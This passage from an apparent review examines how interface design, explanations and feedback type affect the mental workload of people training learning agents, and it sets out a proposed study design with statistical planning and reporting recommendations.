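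The information an interface shows may affect the trainer's workload as much as how the trainer responds. In the user study for *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people adjusted a reward function by hand for an agent that had to land on a pad. Those who saw a score for how well their function matched the intended behaviour gave lower overall NASA-TLX ratings than those who did not (p = 0.02), and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20%.

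The paper lists improvements in effort, frustration and success, but not in mental demand, so the lower ratings don't necessarily mean that participants thought less. People who can see that their changes are working may feel less burdened even if the changes are no easier to work out.

### What the trainer brings

Designers can also have the program show the trainer explanations of its predictions. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested this with a program that learned to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. It used active learning, in which a program selects the examples it is least certain about and a person provides the answers.

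The analysis included 36 people recruited online, with 12 in each of three groups. One group saw a person's details, such as age and occupation, and judged that person's income. Another also saw the program's prediction and said whether it was right. The third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the details that had influenced it most, and rated this explanation as well. Everyone answered 20 questions from a program that had just started learning and 20 from one that had almost finished. They rated workload on two items from the NASA-TLX, each from 1 to 5.

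| What the trainer saw | Workload, early program | Workload, late program |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Details and prediction | 2.71 | 2.67 |
| Details, prediction and explanation | 3.00 | 3.14 |

Average workload rises with the amount of information, and more than half of the increase appears when only the prediction is added. However, Ghai and colleagues report that explanations increased workload compared with details alone only for people with AI experience (p = 0.04). They suggest that these people examined the explanations more carefully.

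That finding depends on very few people, because only 11 of the 36 participants had no knowledge of AI, fewer than four per group. Most of the others had only "little knowledge", so the comparison is mostly between people with no knowledge and people with a little, rather than between novices and experts. The explanation group also had to give an extra rating after every question, which may account for some of the added workload.

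Knowledge of the task changed how explanations affected people's judgments, but Ghai and colleagues report no matching effect on workload. Explanations helped people who had done well in a practice round give more correct answers, but made people who had done badly more likely to accept wrong predictions. A trainer may therefore find an explanation easy because they have accepted it without checking.

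The researchers also measured need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy thinking. People with a low need for cognition generally reported a higher workload than those with a high need, except in the group that only confirmed or rejected predictions. Explanations lowered satisfaction only among people with a low need for cognition.

The explanations did change what trainers said. Those who saw only predictions commented mostly on a person's job, while those who saw the bar chart commented on a wider range of details and most often said that the program gave a detail too much or too little weight. The chart may have helped them find the fault, but about 45% of the comments on explanations contained too little information to be useful. None of the comments could improve the program, because it learned only from the answers about income.

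#### Explanations for people who aren't training

In two more recent studies, explanations lowered workload, but the people who received them weren't training anything.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed 70 people videos of an agent that failed to make coffee in a simulated kitchen. Someone had moved, blocked or removed an object, and people had to work out what had changed. About half of them also saw software-generated pictures, called counterfactual states, of the situation the agent would have needed to act correctly. People with the pictures identified the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. They also rated their workload lower on the raw NASA-TLX (p < 0.001) and took about the same amount of time.

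Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, studied 11 experienced air traffic controllers and 10 students. A program proposed ways to keep aircraft apart, either with no explanation or with a heat map of safe and unsafe routes. The researchers estimated workload from EEG signals, using the ratio of theta activity at the front of the head to alpha activity further back. This ratio tends to rise with mental effort, and it was lower with the heat maps than with no explanation (p = 0.034).

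There was no evidence that the effect differed between experts and students (p = 0.94), but 21 people are too few to rule out a difference. In interviews, the experts generally favoured the plain version and worried that the maps would clutter the display and hide important information. Their opinions therefore conflict with the EEG results, and the controllers gave no workload ratings that might help explain why.

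The published figures also show that the heat maps account for 1.6% of the total variation in the EEG measure, expertise for about 3%, and differences between people in the same group for about 90%. A controller's score therefore depends mostly on the individual, though some of these differences may come from how clearly the electrodes picked up each person's signals.

Singh's participants had to diagnose a fault, and the pictures saved them part of the search. Ghai's participants could judge an income from the details alone, so an explanation gave them more to read and rate. An explanation may therefore lower workload when it replaces a step the person would otherwise have to do, and raise it when it adds one. If so, trainers might find counterfactual states easier to give if the agent showed them the situation it had expected, because they could edit a picture instead of inventing one,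 though neither study tested this.

### What carries over to other cases

Although workload depends on the task, the interface and the person, some findings from one training system may still apply to another. Trainers in every system have to watch the agent, judge what it does and enter a message, and some results recur across very different settings.

People dislike agents that don't reliably follow advice. They complained about this when advising by speech and by arrow keys, in fully visible and partly hidden mazes, and with and without hazards. The experiments differed in too many ways to easily isolate the effect of hiding part of the maze, but finding the same complaint across them makes it more convincing. However, this result is about frustration and may not hold for mental demand.

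Translating an intention into the machine's terms also seems to take thought in different contexts. It took thought for people moving a robot arm with a joystick, and in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, people with paralysis found fixed settings more mentally demanding than comments in their own words.

Telling people where to look may also lower their workload. The pictures of expected situations did so in Singh's study, and workload also fell in Merker and colleagues' study when a robot told people which aspect of its motion to concentrate on.

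These studies show only the direction of each effect, and none gives an amount that a designer could apply elsewhere. For instance, Banerjee and colleagues' 0.14 points per question comes from plates with at most three questions, and nobody knows whether the thirtieth question would add the same amount.

Other patterns do not hold from one task to another. A two-second delay was the worst option in one maze and the least frustrating in another. People also preferred different kinds of feedback for landing a spacecraft and captioning a photograph.

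The effect of expertise on workload is also inconsistent. Cognitive load theory predicts that expertise lowers load, but people with AI experience in Ghai's study reported more workload from explanations, and the heat maps had a similar effect on expert and student controllers. This is partly because "expertise" can mean knowing the task, knowing how learning programs work, or being used to the interface. A trainer who knows the route through a maze should find it easier to think of a better action, but one who knows how the program learns may have more to check.

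## How should the workload of a new training interface be tested?

Suppose a team has built an interface that lets a trainer add "turn left instead" to a "no", and wants to know whether the correction makes training more demanding. Koppol and colleagues had the same people give several kinds of feedback, but no agent learned from it. Krening and Feigh used learning agents but no rating of mental demand. A study that fills both gaps could look like this:

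| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Everyone gives simple feedback, feedback with required corrections, and feedback with optional corrections |
| Agent | Half of the trainers teach a learning agent, and half respond to recordings |
| Environment | Everyone trains in a grid world that waits for them and a lunar lander that doesn't |
| Interface | Half of the trainers use keys, and half use speech |
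| Sessions | Three visits on different days, one for each kind of feedback, with 40 minutes in each environment |
| People | 144, with 36 in each combination of agent and interface |

A smaller team could drop parts of this plan, but each part rules out a particular mistake.

### Simple, required and optional feedback

The baseline is simple feedback, meaning approval or disapproval alone, because the team wants to know what the correction adds. A workload score for the new interface alone would be hard to interpret, since nobody has established how high a score is acceptable. To make the comparison fair, the team should tune the learning algorithm as carefully for simple feedback as for corrections, and use the same screen and the same key for "no" in both conditions.

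If trainers must give a correction with every "no", the team can measure how long corrections take even for mistakes that are hard to correct. Trainers also need a "can't say" key, because some would otherwise guess. The team can then report how often trainers press it.

Making corrections optional shows how often people choose to make them. It doesn't give a good estimate of the effort a correction takes, because trainers will probably correct the easy mistakes and skip the others. The team can check this directly with the recordings. If people see the same mistake under both rules, the team can compare how many corrected it when corrections were optional with how long it took when they were required.

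An experiment by Coroiu and colleagues suggests that voluntary feedback can also differ in quality from prompted feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates while a robot moved around them, and gave a thumbs up or down on whether it kept enough distance. Some rated the robot whenever they liked, while the others answered a prompt after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt. People with prompts gave more ratings (9.2 on average, compared with 5.2), but their ratings were more often positive (93%, compared with 78%) and were a poorer guide to how safe they said they had felt. The prompts may have come too late to capture the moments when the robot got too close. They also appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged a thumbs up.

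Coroiu and colleagues excluded four people who gave no feedback. A study of optional corrections should keep such people in the analysis, since never using the option is a possible outcome.

### The same people, in every order

People use rating scales so differently that the team should have each trainer try every kind of feedback and compare that trainer's own ratings. The order should vary between trainers, because practice and boredom would otherwise favour some kinds of feedback over others. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* used a Latin square, in which each method appears equally often in each position. With three kinds of feedback, a Latin square needs only three orders, but simple feedback might then come right after required corrections whenever it isn't first. Using all six possible orders avoids this.

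Balancing the order doesn't remove every effect of earlier visits. Someone who has spent a visit naming better actions may keep thinking of them in a later visit when the interface accepts only "no", which would make simple feedback look harder than it is. As a check, the team can compare first visits only. This comparison is less precise because different people use each interface, but none of them has a habit from an earlier visit.

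People may also arrive in different mental states. In their typing experiment, Babaei and colleagues showed everyone a calming one-minute video of a fish tank before the main tasks. The team testing the interface could do the same before each block.

### A learning agent and recordings

If corrections help an agent learn faster, its trainer soon has fewer mistakes to deal with. Low workload ratings at the end of the session could then mean that corrections are easy to give or that there was little left to correct. Babaei and colleagues note that failure can make people feel a higher workload, so a trainer whose agent learns slowly and keeps crashing may rate the feedback as demanding even though pressing "no" is easy.

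Recordings solve this problem because the agent's mistakes don't depend on the trainer's feedback. The team could record agents at several stages of training, divide the clips into three sets of similar difficulty, and rotate the sets so that each one appears equally often with each kind of feedback. No trainer would then see the same clip twice, except for a few repeated to check consistency.

Trainers should know that they are watching recordings, or they may wonder why the agent ignores them. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, the researchers told participants that the robot followed pre-recorded logic, to reduce the pressure to give answers that would please the researchers.

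But a test using only recordings would miss the main benefit of richer feedback, which is that the agent needs less of it, so the two halves of the study have to be read together.

| Effort with corrections, learning agent | Effort with corrections, recordings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | Each correction is harder to give, but faster learning makes up for it |
| Lower | Lower | Corrections are easier to give than a plain "no" |
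| Higher | Higher | Corrections are harder to give, and faster learning doesn't make up for it |
| Higher | About the same | Corrections are hard to give to an agent that keeps moving, or the agent uses them badly |

When the interface trains a learning agent, the team also has to decide when to stop training. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a fixed training time, and its group interface produced a better policy than pairwise comparison in seven of ten sessions. But the researchers don't claim statistical significance, and ten coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

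A fixed training time makes the policies comparable but doesn't show how much feedback each method needs to reach a given standard. The team can measure both by running every block for 40 minutes and noting when the agent first reaches a target score. Some agents will never reach it, and the team should report how many, because leaving them out would make the method that fails more often look better than it is.

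### Two environments and two interfaces

The environments should differ in a way that might change the workload. In the grid world, the robot can wait while the trainer thinks, but the lunar lander keeps falling, so the trainer has to remember the moment of the mistake while naming a better action. The team can therefore predict that corrections will add more effort in the lander than in the grid world.

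The messages should be the same in both interfaces. If trainers pressed a key for "no" but spoke their corrections, a difference in effort could come from speaking rather than from correcting. In this test, half of the trainers give all their feedback by key and the other half give all of theirs by speech.

Forty minutes is longer than most sessions in published studies; Coroiu and colleagues capped theirs at 15 minutes. To look for fatigue, the team can compare the last ten minutes of a block with the first ten, and test whether effort rises more with corrections than with simple feedback. This works best with recordings shown in random order, because a learning agent improves while its trainer gets tired. Even two blocks in a row are much shorter than an annotator's working day, so a company that employs annotators would need a longer follow-up.

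### Three kinds of measurement

The main measure should be the trainer's rating of mental effort on the Paas scale, because the test is about mental workload. Trainers can rate their effort every five minutes and fill in all six NASA-TLX scales at the end of each block.

A behavioural measure is useful because people may not notice or admit that they are struggling. The software can time every message and play tones in alternate five-minute stretches. If feedback is slower or less accurate in the stretches with tones, the tones are disturbing the training.

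The same study should measure feedback quality, because a trainer can reduce their workload by giving careless corrections. The team can compare each "no" and each correction with the choice of a well-trained agent. It should score the two separately, since a trainer can get one right and the other wrong. Coroiu and colleagues found no clear difference in workload between prompted and voluntary ratings, but they did find a difference in quality.

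Researchers can also use feedback on recordings to train an agent afterwards, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* did with people's ratings. Training a separate agent on each trainer's feedback would show how useful that feedback was when everyone had seen comparable mistakes.

### Checking for missing variables

Cui, Koppol and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021), describe two ways the kind of feedback affects what an agent learns: it determines the form of the training data, and it affects how well the person teaches, which changes the quality and amount of the data. They found no study that had directly tested how differences in ease of use or cognitive load affect what the agent learns. A team testing a new interface can use their survey as a list of things to control or record.

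| Variable in the survey | What the team can do |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent chooses what to ask about | Use the same rule for all three kinds of feedback |
| Whether the agent updates during the session | Compare the learning agent with the recordings |
| What the trainer believes the agent has learned | Ask trainers to predict its next action from time to time |
| Whether people are teaching or just doing the task well | Give everyone the same instructions about the agent |
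| Errors in the feedback | Score judgements and corrections separately |
| Which situations the feedback covers | Record where trainers comment and where they stay silent |
| Amount of feedback | Count messages and corrections |

It is easy to overlook the trainer's beliefs when testing workload. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Hedlund and colleagues in which a robot's performance affected what people thought of the robot and of their own teaching. A trainer who has lost confidence may put less effort into corrections, and so report a low workload even if corrections are hard to make.

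The interface also needs a rule for how the agent interprets a trainer's silence. Some algorithms treat silence as approval, which can speed up learning. But a trainer who is working out a correction is also silent, so the agent could count the pause as approval of its next few actions.

The survey leaves out the environment and the physical interface to focus on features that apply everywhere. Someone who relied on it alone could therefore miss two of the variables most likely to affect workload.

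### How many people

To compare two kinds of feedback in the same people, the team can estimate the sample size with

n ≈ 7.85/d² + 2,

where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of people's individual differences. The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A medium difference of 0.5 standard deviations needs about 34 people, and a difference of 0.3 needs about 90.

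Testing each kind of feedback on a separate group would take many more people. If people's scores for the two kinds of feedback correlate at 0.5, detecting the medium difference with separate groups takes about 64 people per group, or 128 in total.

The team will make two main comparisons, testing required and optional corrections each against simple feedback. If it halves the significance threshold to account for this, it will need about 41 people instead of 34. The plan assigns 72 people to a learning agent and 72 to recordings, so each half of the study is large enough by itself. The 36 people in each combination also divide evenly among six orders of feedback and two orders of environment.

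Some people won't return for all three visits. In Babaei and colleagues' online experiment, which took only 30 to 40 minutes, 188 people started and 100 finished. The team should therefore recruit extra people and replace each dropout with someone who follows the same order.

Even without dropouts, the plan takes 576 hours of training. A team that can't run that many could test 36 people with one interface and recordings only. That would be enough to detect a medium difference, but the result would apply only to that interface and would not include any benefit from faster learning.

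### Does the effect differ between environments?

Koppol and colleagues tested two tasks but chose not to compare the effects of feedback between them. One of their reasons was that separate groups had done the two tasks, and ratings from different people aren't reliably comparable. In the plan here, everyone trains in both environments, so the team can calculate for each person

(correction − simple)lander − (correction − simple)grid.

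If someone rates the effort of simple feedback at 3 and corrections at 4 in the grid world, and at 4 and 7 in the lander, then corrections added (7 − 4) − (4 − 3) = 2 more points of effort in the lander than in the grid world. The team calculates this number for each person and tests whether the average differs from zero.

A common mistake is to test each environment separately and compare which results are statistically significant. Suppose corrections add 8 points to the NASA-TLX score in the lander, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 15, and 5 points in the grid world, with an interval from −2 to 12. Only the lander result is significant, but the two effects differ by just 3 points. If the estimates are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −7 to 13, so there is no good evidence that the effect of corrections depends on the environment.

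Tests for an interaction usually need more people, because a difference between two differences is less certain than either alone. If the extra effort in one environment is unrelated to the extra effort in the other, the standard deviation of the difference between them is √2 times as large. An interaction as large as the medium difference then needs about 65 people, and an interaction half that size needs about 250. The plan could detect the larger interaction but would probably miss the smaller one.

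The end of the rating scale can also create an interaction that isn't real. Someone who rates simple feedback at 8 out of 9 in the lander task can add only one point for corrections, however hard they are. Babaei and colleagues recommend a cumulative probit model, which estimates differences on an underlying scale of workload instead of treating rating points as equal steps. An interaction that appears only in the raw ratings is not convincing evidence of a real one.

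### When the difference is not significant

Babaei and colleagues warn that a non-significant difference in ratings doesn't show that two designs have the same workload. They cite a review that found that studies at the CHI conference had about 20 participants on average. With 20 participants, even a study in which each person tries both designs would miss a medium difference about 44% of the time.

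Coroiu and colleagues report "no credible differences" in cognitive load and conclude that prompting people provides more data without additional effort. But the estimated difference was −0.15, with a 95% credible interval from −0.78 to 0.48. The interval's width suggests that the units are standard deviations, in which case the data are consistent with anything from a fairly large difference in one direction to a medium one in the other. They also found no credible difference in the time per rating, but people with prompts gave more ratings. If each rating took equally long, people with prompts spent about 76% more time on feedback in total.

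To show that two kinds of feedback are about equally demanding, the team has to decide beforehand the largest difference it would consider unimportant, such as one point on the nine-point effort scale. In an equivalence test with that limit, the team can claim equal workload only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −1 and 1. If one point is half a standard deviation and the true difference is zero, about 36 people give an 80% chance of passing. If one point is 0.3 standard deviations, the team needs about 97.

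### The break-even point

Fewer messages can still take more time. Suppose an agent reaches the target after either 400 approvals and disapprovals at 2 seconds each or 250 counterfactuals at 4 seconds each. The counterfactuals would take 1,000 seconds in total, 200 more than the approvals and disapprovals.

| Feedback | Messages | Seconds per message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 400 | 2 | 800 s |
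| Counterfactual with every message | 250 | 4 | 1,000 s |
| Counterfactual with 30% of messages | 250 | 2, plus 2 for a counterfactual | 650 s |

With a counterfactual in every message, the number of interactions falls by 37.5% but the time rises by 25%. Writing N for the number of messages and t for the time each one takes, richer feedback saves time only if

t(richer) / t(simple) < N(simple) / N(richer).

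Here the right side is 400/250 = 1.6, so each richer message must take less than 1.6 times as long, or 3.2 seconds.

If trainers add a counterfactual to only 75 of the 250 messages, they spend 250 × 2 + 75 × 2 = 650 seconds, less than with simple feedback. This assumes that the agent still needs only 250 messages, although it receives far fewer counterfactuals. At an average of 2.6 seconds per message, optional counterfactuals save time as long as the agent needs no more than 307 messages. Researchers can measure how many it needs only in the half of the study with a learning agent.

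The result also depends on what the team counts as part of a message. If trainers watch the agent for 5 seconds before each message, the totals become 400 × 7 = 2,800 seconds for simple feedback and 250 × 9 = 2,250 seconds for required counterfactuals, so counterfactuals now save about 20% of the time. The team should therefore report watching time and answering time separately.

The time per message may also change during a session as trainers practise or tire. A trainer who has corrected ten wrong turns can probably correct the next one faster, so an average from the first five minutes could overstate how long corrections take. Cui and colleagues describe a proposal by Bıyık and colleagues to measure the effort of a comparison by its duration, its complexity and its similarity to earlier questions.

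#### Why workload scores don't fit the formula

The formula should use seconds rather than NASA-TLX scores because it needs a quantity with a true zero, so that twice the number means twice the burden. NASA-TLX scores don't have this property. However, Cui and colleagues rightly point out that duration doesn't capture the whole burden of teaching.

Suppose trainers rate simple feedback at 40 and counterfactuals at 60. The ratio is 1.5, which is below 1.6, so counterfactuals seem to save work. But people who only wait have scored about 12. If 12 is the real zero, the same ratings become 28 and 48. Their ratio is about 1.7, which is above 1.6, so counterfactuals seem to add work.

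Workload ratings describe a whole session and may already reflect its length, so multiplying them by the number of messages could count the length twice. The team should report time and ratings side by side. If one version takes less time but has higher workload ratings, the team can ask trainers which version they would use again.

### The hardest moments

A low average workload can hide a short period of overload. Suppose one trainer's effort stays at 4 for ten minutes, while another's is 3 for nine minutes and 9 for one. The second trainer has the lower average, 3.6, but during that one minute may not notice anything except the correction they are trying to give. This could be dangerous if they are working next to a moving robot.

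Babaei and colleagues point out that reducing the peak, the average and the accumulated workload may call for different designs. For example, making the agent wait while the trainer thinks could lower the peak but would lengthen the session.

Ratings every five minutes could miss a single minute of high workload. Babaei and colleagues mention the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, a single question that people answer repeatedly during a task. Asking it every minute would interrupt the training, so the team could use it with a few trainers and otherwise look for missed tones and unusually slow messages. The team should report the highest values as well as the averages.

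### What to report

Babaei and colleagues give a minimal list of recommendations for workload studies. Researchers should state how they define workload, why they are measuring it, which questionnaire they used, whether they changed it, and whether people answered on paper or on a screen. They should also decide before the study whether to analyse the total score or the separate scales, and publish the anonymised answers.

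Similar guidance exists for studies with robots. *Checklist to systematically report user studies with robots* covers whether the researchers registered their plan in advance, how they chose the number of participants, and whether people met the robot in person or on video. *The RUSH Checklist*, from a 2026 conference, is much longer, with 106 items. Its developers surveyed 34 experts in two rounds and kept the items that at least 70% agreed on. Following the list should make studies easier to compare, but agreement among experts doesn't prove that it makes them better.

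A formal standard may follow. In May 2026, Bagchi (2026), in *Call for Reviewers*, asked researchers to review a draft of IEEE P3108, a recommended practice for studies of how people interact with robots. The draft has chapters on design, measures and reporting.

Researchers who study trainers should also publish the number of messages, the share that included a correction, the time messages took with and without a correction, and the agent's score throughout training. Other teams could then calculate the break-even point for an agent that learns faster or slower.
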